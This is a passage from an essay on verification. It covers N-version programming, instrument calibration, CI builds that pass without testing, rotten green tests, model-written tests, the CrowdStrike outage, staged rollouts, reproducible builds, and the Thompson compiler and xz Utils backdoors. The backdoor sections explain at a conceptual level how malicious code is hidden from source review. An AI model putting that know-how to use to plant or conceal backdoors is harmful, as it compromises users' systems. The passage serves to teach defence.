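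Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. He and his colleagues also reported that identical faults were rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. Avižienis's experiment had not tested for independent failure. A later study led by NASA tested for it with 20 programs and also rejected independence.

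Using several versions still reduced failures a great deal. The reply gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million inputs for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three that vote. Given the individual programs' failure rates, the figure for groups would have been about 1 per million if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small problem they had studied, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works.

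In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They used tools from five suppliers and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

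Here too, voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but not the ones that programs shared. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. But the groups that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, so most of them must have contained at least two programs with the same mistake.

Even this kind of experiment may be impractical for the most critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software requires. Joint failures would be so rare that testers could not run the programs long enough to count them.

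### Whether there is any ground truth

Someone might object that the Hubble investigation only replaced one instrument's readings with those of others. The Board checked the reflective null corrector against a refractive null corrector, whose lenses also had to be in the right place. Those lenses had been set with another measuring device, which had been checked against a further standard. No one ever observed the mirror's shape directly. If every measurement comes from an instrument, and every instrument has to be checked against another, then perhaps ground truth does not exist.

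Philosophers of measurement take this regress seriously. *Measurement Hermeneutics and Standardization*, a conference abstract, finds a circle of this kind in the work of Hasok Chang, Bas van Fraassen and Eran Tal. A good example is the thermometer, whose history Chang has studied. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, an experimenter has to know the temperature at each step, which requires a thermometer she already trusts.

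Chang argues that measurement improves by repeated correction and needs no perfect starting point. People began with their sense of hot and cold and built instruments that mostly agreed with it. But the same lukewarm water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other. The instruments proved more consistent, so people trusted them over the sense when the two disagreed. Better instruments led to better theories of heat, which people then used to find errors in the instruments.

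Tal puts more weight on the theory of the instrument. He distinguishes an instrument's indications from measurement outcomes (Venner 2022, *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*). At Danbury the indication was a genuine set of straight fringes, and the outcome was the claim that the mirror was the right hyperboloid. Perkin-Elmer inferred the outcome from the indication using a model of the null corrector that placed the lens 1.3 mm from its actual position.

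One way to test such a model is to use instruments that depend on different models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* describes a proposal by Frigerio and colleagues (2010) that measurement requires consistent results across different environments and different instruments. They call a set-up that meets only the first condition "pre-measurement". The reflective null corrector was so consistent that the fringes it produced with the inverse null corrector in 1990 were virtually identical to those from 1982. But it failed the second condition the first time anyone compared it with another instrument.

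The Board's case met both. Comparing star images from the cameras in orbit with computer simulations implied an error equivalent to 0.43 wave at 632.8 nm. The 1981 fringes from the refractive null corrector implied 0.4 wave, and an optical calculation from the measured position of the lens also gave about 0.4. Any of these results could have been wrong, but a camera defect, a badly spaced pair of lenses and a misread ruler have little in common, so they would be very unlikely to all produce the same error in the same direction.

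I think this answers the strong form of the objection. Every determination of the mirror's shape came from a fallible instrument, but that doesn't make them all equally good. The answer is limited in the way Knight and Leveson found, because instruments correct each other only where their faults differ, and people can be wrong about whether they do. Ground truth in this sense is therefore always open to revision by a new check whose faults differ from those of earlier checks.

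The faulty null corrector became useful once its fault was known. The Board refused to let anyone adjust it or take it apart, because the null correctors were the only direct evidence of the exact shape of the mirror, which was now in orbit. The mirror very closely matched the shape set by the faulty corrector, so engineers who knew where the corrector's lens had been could calculate the mirror's shape. They needed it to design the corrective optics that NASA planned to send up by shuttle in 1993.

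## Passing builds whose tests check nothing

A software test compares what a program does with what it should do, as Perkin-Elmer's opticians used a null corrector to compare a mirror with a template. Their template was wrong, but they did make the comparison. A CI service can show a green tick when no comparison has been made, because it only runs a list of commands and reads their exit codes.

### What a CI service observes

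GitHub, where developers store code and run CI, shows an exit code of 0 as "success" and any other exit code as "failure", according to its *Setting exit codes for actions*. The same rule applies whether a command runs 4,000 tests or only prints the date.

The tests' exit code can get lost before the service reads it. Suppose a developer wants to keep a copy of the test output and writes this line:

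```
run-tests | tee results.txt
```

In a build step such as `run-tests | tee test.log`, the vertical bar passes the test output to `tee`, which displays it and saves it in a file. By default, a Unix shell gives the whole line the exit code of its last command. `tee` returns 0 once it has saved the file, so the build passes however many tests failed. The shell option `pipefail` fixes this. Someone can also discard the exit code on purpose by writing `run-tests || true`, perhaps to get past one broken test, and then forget to remove it.

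Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On the Illusion of Success*, call a job a silent failure if the service marks it as successful although it did not complete its task. Of the 92 public reports of such failures they read, 28% involved problems with saving or passing on the files a job produces, 23% involved caching errors and 18% involved ignored exit codes. Engineers at Telus, the Canadian telecommunications company where they did the rest of their study, described test jobs that silently skipped faulty files because of caching. The percentages are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how common silent failures are, and people can only report the ones they notice.

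A job that never runs can also produce a pass. GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the job is required. A team might run its slow tests only when certain files change. If someone gets that condition wrong, the tests stop running but the job still reports success.

Teams can also tell the service to ignore a failure. *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) studied this on Travis CI, then the most popular CI service among GitHub projects. A Travis CI build has one or more jobs, which often test the program in different environments, such as different versions of Ruby or Java. If a team marks a job with the setting `allow_failure`, the build can pass even if that job fails. Of 496,240 passing builds, 59,904 (12%) contained at least one failure that the team had chosen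 to ignore. In a typical build of this kind, a quarter of the jobs had failed.

This does not mean that 12% of the passing programs were broken, because the setting also lets a team try out a new platform before supporting it. One project, rubycas-client, used it this way. In one of its passing builds, 33 of the 38 jobs failed, but anyone who used one of the other five combinations could have trusted the tick. The developers later got all 33 to pass and removed the setting. But the tick looks the same whether a failing job is part of a brief experiment or has been failing for years. In 23 projects the setting was on in every build, and one project in the study kept it for its entire five-year history.

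Developers can also get used to failures that the service does display. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) describes how the teams behind 21 GitHub repositories responded to failing workflows, which are automated sequences of jobs. Four teams ignored some failures or abandoned the workflow. In one case, a developer wrote, "I have not looked at the results in years". The operators at Three Mile Island had similarly become used to lit alarms.

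### Tests whose assertions never run

Even when every job runs and every exit code reaches the service, the tests can check nothing. Most tests contain assertions, statements that make the test fail if some condition is false. A test framework (the software that runs the tests) normally counts a test as passing if no assertion failed and nothing crashed. *Rotten Green Unit Tests* (Robinson, 2021) describes a green test as one that "doesn't fail".

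Here is a test of an invoicing program:

```python
def test_overdue_invoices():
    invoices = find_overdue(sample_data)
    for invoice in invoices:
        assert invoice.days_late > 0
```

The test is meant to check that every invoice the program lists as overdue really is late. If the sample data contain no late invoices, or a bug makes `find_overdue` always return an empty list, the loop runs zero times. Python never reaches the assertion, so the test passes. It would pass even if the last line were `assert 1 == 2`. In logic, too, "every invoice in the list is late" is true of an empty list.

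*Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) named this kind of test. A rotten green test passes and contains assertions, but does not execute them. One of the paper's examples comes from Pharo, a programming language with its own development environment. The test wrote a collection of items to a stream, separated by commas, and was then meant to loop over the output and compare each item with the original. Its author had misunderstood how streams work and looked for the output in a variable that was always empty, so the loop compared nothing. Someone reported the problem in February 2013, but the test was green, and the report was closed without action. The test was still there at the end of 2017.

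Ten tests of Pharo's compiler began with a condition that should have skipped them when the source code was unavailable. Its author had written the condition backwards, so it skipped them whenever the source code was available. Five more tests were meant to check how Pharo rewrites certain logical expressions while a program is running. A bug in the rewriting, which the tests should have detected, inserted an early exit into the tests before their assertions, so the assertions never ran.

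Delplanque and colleagues built a tool called DrTest to find rotten tests. It first scans the code and lists the tests that contain assertions, including tests that call a helper, a separate piece of code where developers keep checks they use often. DrTest then replaces the assertion and helper methods with wrappers that record each call and run the original method. Finally, it runs the tests one at a time and compares the recorded calls with the list. DrTest labels a passing test rotten if it contains assertions but executed none. A test with no assertions is labeled a smoke test, which developers write only to check whether the program runs without crashing.

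The first version recorded whether any assertion had run but not which one, so a trivial assertion at the top of a rotten test would have hidden the problem. Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) traced individual assertions in a larger study with the same title and found 294 rotten tests among 19,905 in Pharo projects, or about 1.5%. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, used similar methods on 67 popular Java projects and found 427 rotten tests in 26 of them. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) reports 183 rotten assertions in the tests of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and one in the tests of Google Test, the framework that the paper's author had modified to detect them.

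These figures can't be compared directly, because the LLVM figure counts assertions and the other two count tests. They also include some harmless cases. Of the 427 Java tests, 253 had an assertion that didn't run because a condition was not met, but such a test may still check something. One of them expects one result on Java 9 and another on older versions, so each run executes only one of its two assertions. The 110 tests that Martinez and colleagues call fully rotten are closer to the invoice example. Robinson got false alarms from deliberately disabled tests and from tests meant for another operating system.

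Fixing a rotten test can be simple. One of LLVM's tests looped over a list that was always empty and asserted that each entry had a size of 1. Robinson replaced the loop with an assertion that the list is empty, and this assertion runs every time the test does.

### Where the expected answer comes from

An assertion is useful only if the answer it expects is correct. A test oracle is the procedure for deciding whether a program's observed behaviour is correct, and for many programs an oracle is hard to find. A tester can work out an invoice total by hand, but not the correct output of a climate simulation or of a program written to calculate a number that nobody knows yet. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker discussed such programs in 1982 and called them "non-testable".

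In practice, testers use partial oracles. They may check a property that any correct answer must have. For example, a sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original. They may write a second program and compare its output with the first's, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. They may also save the program's current output and compare later versions with it. This detects changes, but if the saved output is wrong, the test will fail when someone corrects the mistake.

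The weakest oracle is the rule that a program shouldn't crash. In a 2015 survey of the oracle problem, Earl Barr and colleagues called this kind of rule an implicit oracle because it requires no knowledge of what the program is for. A fully rotten test has no other oracle, so a pass is evidence that the code runs but almost no evidence that its answers are right.

### Code coverage

Many teams judge their tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Consider a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

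```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

Calling `larger(5, 3)` runs the first `return`, and `larger(2, 7)` runs the second. A test that makes both calls covers every line even if it checks neither result, because coverage records only which code was executed.

This is why Delplanque and colleagues consider a rotten test worse than no test. If nobody had tested Pharo's printing method, a coverage report might have shown the gap. The rotten test ran the method, so the report listed the method as covered.

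An ordinary coverage tool would have found the assertions that never run if someone had used it to measure the tests. In *Rotten Green Tests project*, a discussion on LLVM's forum, one developer asked whether a coverage tool could do this. Robinson agreed that it could, but replied that "no-one *has* done that". Teams usually measure the coverage of the program and assume that the tests themselves run in full.

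High coverage might still be a useful sign if careful teams tend to have both high coverage and good assertions. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes tested whether coverage predicts fault detection in Java programs. They drew random sets of tests from each program's full suite and compared the sets' coverage with the number of small artificial faults they detected. Larger sets do better on both, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Among those, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate, according to the summary in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) quotes their conclusion: "High levels of coverage do not indicate that a test suite is effective."

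Other researchers had been more positive about coverage. Wong and colleagues found that fault detection was more closely related to coverage than to the number of tests, and Namin and Andrews found that both mattered. A later study by Zhang and Mesbah found that a suite's effectiveness correlated strongly with its number of assertions. We would expect this if checking a program's results matters more than running its code, though a suite with more assertions usually has more tests as well.

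Holding the number of tests constant is not obviously right. Someone choosing between two existing suites can use coverage as a rough guide even if it only reflects their size, although she could just as well count the tests. A manager who wants to require 90% coverage needs to know whether raising coverage makes tests better, so the comparison of equal-sized suites is more relevant to him. His developers could also reach the target by calling code without checking the results, which would break any earlier correlation between coverage and test quality.

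### Mutation testing

The artificial faults in Inozemtseva and Holmes's study came from mutation testing, which checks a program's tests by changing the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise, the mutant survives.

Suppose the tests for `larger` assert that `larger(5, 3)` is 5 and `larger(2, 7)` is 7. Both pass on the original function. A tool might then make these four mutants:

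| Change | `larger(5, 3)` | `larger(2, 7)` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 5 | 7 | Tests pass |
| `>` becomes `<` | 3 | 2 | Killed |
| `return a` becomes `return b` | 3 | 7 | Killed |
| `return b` becomes `return a` | 5 | 2 | Killed |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 5 | 7 | Survives |

The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number made, here 3/4 or 75%. Suppose the developer deletes the second assertion but keeps the call. Coverage stays at 100%, but the third mutant also survives and the score falls to 50%. If she deletes both assertions, the score falls to zero. Mutation testing can therefore expose a test that runs code without checking it, including a rotten one. Another developer in the LLVM discussion called it his "ultimate favourite idea" for this reason.

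The surviving mutant in the table differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, where it returns `a` instead of `b`. Since these are the same number, the mutant is not a fault and no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score if they recognize it, which would give these tests 3/3.

Recognizing an equivalent mutant is easy in a four-line function but can take a long time in a large program. No general method can decide whether any two programs always behave alike, so someone has to examine many of the surviving mutants. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 mutants, of which 100 are equivalent, and a suite kills 810. The score is 81%, rising to 90% if someone finds and excludes all the equivalent mutants. A score below 100% may therefore reflect weak tests or equivalent mutants. Running the tests on thousands of mutants also takes a lot of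 computing time, which is one reason teams often settle for coverage.

Mutants may not be good substitutes for real faults. A mutation tool alters existing code, so it can't easily imitate a case that everybody forgot. If the invoicing program never charges tax, no change to a single operator will reveal the omission. Papadakis and colleagues compared mutation scores with the detection of real bugs, mostly using tests written by people. They found that much of the correlation disappeared among suites of equal size, just as Inozemtseva and Holmes had found for coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes had themselves used mutants to measure effectiveness, so they had compared one proxy with another.

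### Tests written by language models

Language models can write hundreds of tests in minutes, and researchers have mostly judged these tests by coverage. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) reviewed sixteen earlier evaluations, only four of which measured whether the tests found real bugs.

They then made this comparison themselves with Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects that includes the code before and after each repair. They chose 318 methods (functions belonging to a larger piece of code) that had contained a bug. Eleven models, some in two modes, wrote tests for the faulty and repaired versions of each method, producing 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests.

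The results depended on which version of the code the model had been given. When it was given the repaired code, Zhao and colleagues checked whether its tests would fail on the faulty version, as they should if someone introduced the bug later. In this case, some coverage measures and the mutation score were useful for comparing models. They also found little sign that the number of tests explained the correlation, which contradicts the two earlier studies.

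When the model saw the faulty code and its tests were meant to expose the bug, coverage was no longer a reliable guide. Mutation testing could not be used at all because it requires tests that pass on the original program. Tests that expose the bug fail on that program, so mutation testing would discard the tests the developer wants.

The oracle problem probably explains much of this difference. Suppose a developer mistakenly writes `return a` on both return lines of `larger`. A model that reads this code may use the program as its own oracle and write a test that expects `larger(2, 7)` to return 2. The test passes and helps to cover every line. It will fail as soon as someone repairs the function, even though the code is then correct.

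A model can do better than this if it infers the code's purpose. The name `larger` strongly suggests that 2 is wrong. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which models wrote tests that exposed bugs in the code they were given, but less often than when they had been given correct code. Another study found that documentation helps. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at inferring what a developer meant. But where neither the code nor the documentation reveals the intention, a better model has no more information than a weaker one.

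The study suggests that if the code already works, a high mutation score is some evidence that model-written tests will catch later mistakes. If nobody knows whether the code works, the expected answers need to come from somewhere else, such as a specification or a person who knows what the program should do.

### Rerunning until the build is green

Developers call a test flaky when it passes and fails at random on the same code. The cause may be a slow network, an overloaded server, or a fault in the program that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order. Developers usually respond by running the build again.

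*Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020) counted 56,522 restarted builds in about ten weeks of 2019. Of these, 48% had failed and 31% had "errored", which on Travis CI means that a command broke down before the tests began. An errored build gives very little evidence about the program, so running it again loses little. Restarting a failed build may discard more evidence, because one of its main commands, often the tests, returned a non-zero exit code.

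In the first worked example, broken programs pass 30% of the time and working ones pass 98% of the time. At these rates, a broken program passes at least one of n independent runs with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. The table shows the effect of allowing more runs when a developer stops at the first passing build.

| Runs allowed | Working program gets a pass | Broken program gets a pass | Likelihood ratio |
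|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 99.96% | 51% | 2.0 |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 66% | 1.5 |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97% | 1.03 |

The second run raises the false passes from 30% to 51%. Rerunning still feels harmless because that run also removes nearly all of the false fails. Further runs mainly let more broken programs through.

Five runs would be strong evidence if the developer required all of them to pass. A broken program would pass all five only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵) and a working one 90% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 370. But she would also reject one working change in ten.

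Both calculations depend on the runs being independent. An average miss rate of 30% could also mean that the tests always miss three broken programs in ten and always catch the other seven. Rerunning would then let no more broken programs through, but requiring five passes would not stop any either. Most suites are probably somewhere between these extremes. A developer can roughly estimate where hers lies by running it several times on each of a set of programs she knows are broken, such as non-equivalent mutants.

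At Telus, Aïdasso and colleagues found that developers had rerun 11% of successful jobs, and that these reruns made up 51% of all reruns without a code change. More than a third of them came over 24 hours after the job, whereas developers usually reran failed jobs within 15 minutes. The researchers interpret this as a sign of silent failures that someone noticed late, which fits what the engineers told them. But a developer might also rerun a successful job for ordinary reasons, such as reinstalling the same version of a program. The number of reruns is therefore a proxy for silent failures, and counting the failures directly would mean checking what each job had done.

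## The CrowdStrike update that passed validation

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file that crashed millions of Windows computers. The file had passed an automatic check that compared it with a written definition of CrowdStrike's software, but one number in the definition did not match the software. CrowdStrike did not run the new file in the software before releasing it.

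### The sensor and its content files

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, watches for signs of an attack through a sensor installed on each customer's computer. On Windows, the sensor includes drivers that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies want kernel drivers because they start early, can monitor activity across the whole system and are hard for an attacker to switch off. But kernel code can't fail and restart as an ordinary program does, so a serious fault in it stops the whole computer.

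CrowdStrike sends out detection rules as data so that it can respond to new attacks without releasing a new sensor each time. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how this works. Suppose an analyst wants to detect an attack that uses a named pipe, a channel through which programs on one computer exchange data. When a program creates a pipe, the sensor collects a fixed set of facts about the event, called inputs. The analyst writes a rule with a pattern for each input. A pattern can be specific, such as a particular name, or a wildcard, which matches anything.

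Her editing tool reads the list of inputs from a definitions file, which gives their number and kind for each type of event. CrowdStrike bundles her rule with others into a content file, which it calls a "channel file". Before release, the Content Validator checks the content file against the definitions file. The sensors then download the content file, and their Content Interpreter compares the inputs from each event with the patterns in the rules.

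The number of inputs therefore appeared in two places, the definitions file and the sensor's code. Sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024, was the first that could apply such rules to named pipe events. For these events, the definitions file listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.

The content file agreed with the definition, although CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) makes it sound malformed with the looser wording that the sensor expected 20 inputs and the update provided 21. The company later fixed the mismatch by making the sensor supply 21 inputs.

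### The failure on 19 July

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC. The new version of content file 291 contained two new rules for named pipes, and one had a specific pattern for the 21st input, which no earlier rule had used. The Content Validator approved the rule because it found 21 inputs in the definitions file.

Sensors on computers that were online downloaded the file. The next time Windows notified a sensor about a named pipe, the sensor prepared a list of 20 pointers, each holding the memory address of one input. The new rule required a 21st input, so the Content Interpreter read one place past the end of the list and treated the number there as another pointer. The number passed the code's check for zero, which usually marks a missing value, but it was not a valid memory address. Trying to read from it caused a fault that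 the interpreter's error handling could not catch, and Windows stopped with a blue screen.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Crash reports alone would have given a lower figure, because Microsoft collects only a sample of them, and only from customers who agree to send them.

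By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it could show that nearly all the machines had recovered but not whether the last few had.

### Why the earlier tests passed

CrowdStrike said it released the rules because of a stress test in March, its trust in the Content Validator, and the success of earlier rules for named pipes. The company had also run automated tests while developing version 7.11, but none of this was evidence about the 21st input.

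| Check | Date (2024) | Pattern for the 21st input | Did the interpreter read the 21st input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | Before the February release | Wildcard | No |
| Stress test | 5 March | Matched any value | No |
| First rule released to customers | 5 March | Wildcard | No |
| Three more rules | 8–24 April | Wildcard | No |
| Content Validator | 19 July | Specific | No, because the validator did not run the interpreter |

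A wildcard matches any value, so the interpreter didn't need to read the 21st input. All of these checks would have had the same results if the sensor had supplied 21 inputs, so they had a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether it did. The automated tests did show that the sensor raised the right alerts in those cases, and the stress test showed that the new feature didn't overload the computer.

The stress test used a rule that would match any value of every input. This makes sense for finding the greatest load the rule could put on a machine, but it meant the test could not detect a missing input.

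The earlier rules had run on customers' computers for up to four months, but every computer skipped the 21st input, so more computers or more time would not have exposed the fault. A coverage report would probably have missed the gap too, because the code that retrieves an input could run for the other inputs without ever running for the 21st.

Microsoft also tests drivers through a certification programme that includes static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it, and fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual data. CrowdStrike puts every new Windows sensor through this programme with the newest content files at the time, but the file of 19 July did not exist when Microsoft certified sensor version 7.11. Content files are configuration data and not code, as CrowdStrike stresses, but this data determined where in memory the kernel code tried to read. The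 certificate therefore covered a combination of code and data that customers were no longer running.

CrowdStrike attributed the validator's mistake to a "logic error". But the validator could have applied its definition perfectly and still passed the rule, much as Perkin-Elmer's opticians accurately polished a mirror to the wrong template. Checking a file against a definition is useful because it is quick and can reject malformed files before they reach computers, but a separate check is needed to confirm that the definition matches the program.

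### The six findings and their fixes

CrowdStrike's analysis ended with six findings, each with at least one fix.

| Gap | Fix | Date (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the definition with the sensor's code when building the sensor | The build tool now checks the number of inputs | In use from 27 July |
| The interpreter could read past the end of the list | The interpreter checks the length of the list first, and the sensor now supplies 21 inputs | Check added 25 July; release to customers due by 9 August |
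| Tests used only a wildcard for the 21st input | Automated tests use a specific pattern for every input | Done by 6 August for existing event types |
| The validator relied on the wrong number | It will reject rules that use more inputs than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike did not run each new rule in the interpreter | It now tests every new rule there before release | Done by 6 August |
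| Content files did not go out in stages | New rules go to successively larger groups of computers | Done by 6 August |

The check in the build tool would have exposed the mismatch in February, before any customer had version 7.11. CrowdStrike also used it to confirm that no other event type had the wrong number of inputs. The length check, which runs much later on the customer's computer, would have kept Windows running, though the new rule might have failed to detect anything. Until the validator was fully repaired, CrowdStrike made it accept only wildcards for the 21st input, which protected the sensors that still supplied 20.

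Any one of the first five fixes would probably have prevented the outage. The changes to the build tool and the validator are the narrowest because they only count inputs, so they would miss a definitions file that listed the right number of inputs but described one of them wrongly. Running each new rule in the interpreter can reveal faults that nobody has thought to write a check for. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* similarly criticised the company for relying on the validator instead of testing updates on actual machines.

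Microsoft recommends the more basic change of keeping only a small part of a security product in the kernel and reading content files in an ordinary program that can restart after a failure. Microsoft has some interest in this because it sells competing security products, but its argument about restarting is sound. CrowdStrike replied that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. The two positions are compatible, because a product could keep its driver and still read its content files outside the kernel.

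### Staged rollout

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to content files, which the company wanted to deliver quickly.

A staged rollout sends a change to a small group of machines, called the canary group, before the rest. This measures the effect of the change if someone compares the canary machines with machines that don't yet have it. Both groups run at the same time, so an unusually busy morning should affect them equally. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists what a team needs: a way to send the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good, and a connection between that judgement and the release. Without that connection, the rollout may continue even if the canary machines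 crash.

The group has to be large enough that the fault is likely to crash at least one machine in it. If a fault crashes a share p of machines and the team picks n machines at random, the probability that none of them crashes is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of machines the fault would crash | 100 canaries | 1,000 canaries | 10,000 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
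| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

File 291 crashed machines at the next notification about a named pipe, so releasing it to a hundred canary machines first and waiting briefly would almost certainly have exposed the fault. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that eventually received the file, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Delaying a security update gives attackers more time, but a short delay is enough to reveal a fault this severe.

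Rarer faults make the choice harder. New Relic's *Canary deploys best practices* describes a trade-off between time, size and metrics. Waiting longer gives better data but slows every release, and a larger group represents the other machines better but exposes more people to a bad change. Watching more metrics can catch more kinds of fault but also produces more false alarms, as with the team that checked twenty metrics at once.

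Even a large canary group can miss a fault if its machines differ from the rest, for instance because they all belong to the company's own staff. Comparing the new version with the old one also can't reveal a fault that both versions have. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report the navigation app Waze's estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, a large benefit that still leaves most incidents to other methods.

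Google had an outage of this kind in June 2025. According to its report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google added a feature to its quota-checking software on 29 May and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made during the rollout. Someone made such a change on 12 June, and Google Cloud products began returning errors to customers.

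The staged rollout of version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor had also failed to reveal the mismatch in its code, because no rule yet used the 21st input. The data needed a staged release of its own.

The outage changed industry practice to some extent. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a meeting that September where Microsoft and other security companies discussed how to roll out updates safely. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* (2025), David Weston, then head of Windows security, said that companies in Microsoft's partner programme had to commit to testing their incident response.

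### Hashes and reproducible builds

A test result applies to a customer's computer only if the customer runs what the company tested. A developer can compare two copies of a file with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used method that produces 256 binary digits. If the tested and shipped files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. The customer needs to get the original hash from a safe source, since an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it.

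CrowdStrike had not tested file 291 with sensor 7.11. Checking the file's hash would not have prevented the crash, because there is no evidence that customers received a different file from the one the validator had passed. A company has to identify everything that runs together, including data and settings, to know that its tests apply to its customers.

Hashes also don't show whether a program was built from its published source code, the text that programmers write and review. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Users mostly download binaries, so they rely on someone's claim that a binary came from the published source.

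Reproducible builds let other people check this. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the binary bit for bit. Two people can then build the program separately and compare hashes. The results often differ for harmless reasons. Heise's *Debian 14* mentions timestamps, random identifiers and files that the build tool processes in a different order each time. Developers have to remove these differences first, because otherwise honest builds would mismatch as often as altered ones.

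Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages, recently made reproducibility a condition of release. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now keeps new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable version, if Debian can't reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers said some packages would need exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98% of the builds for the next version were already reproducible.

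### Thompson's compiler

Even a reproducible build depends on the compiler. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed how a compiler could add a backdoor to a program whose source code was clean.

Thompson first altered a compiler to recognise the Unix program that checks passwords and, when compiling it, add code that accepted one extra password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration. The Unix compiler could compile its own source, and the second alteration recognised that source and inserted both alterations into the new binary. Thompson could then compile the altered source once, install the result as the official compiler and delete the alterations from the source. The clean source would still produce an altered compiler, which would produce an altered password program.

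Thompson concluded that examining source code can't protect people from untrusted code. His example also shows why reproducing a build doesn't prove it is safe. If everyone rebuilds the password program with the same altered compiler, they will all get identical binaries with the same backdoor. The builds agree because they share a fault, which is also why Perkin-Elmer's repeated tests agreed.

In a 2009 dissertation, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a way to detect Thompson's alterations. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary came from its source and the builds are reproducible, the final binary will match it bit for bit. If the suspect binary contains the alterations, the two will differ unless the second compiler has been altered in the same way, so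 a match is strong evidence only if the two compilers are unlikely to share the alterations.

### The xz Utils archives

Source code can also exist in more than one version. xz Utils is a set of free file-compression programs, and many Linux systems include its library. On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024) disclosed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had hidden malicious code in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The project kept its source in a public repository, where anyone could read each change, but it also published release archives of source files, which Debian and others used to build their binaries. A build script in the archives contained a line that was not in the repository. This line made the build extract hidden code from files that looked like test data. Those files were also in the repository, but they did nothing without the extra line.

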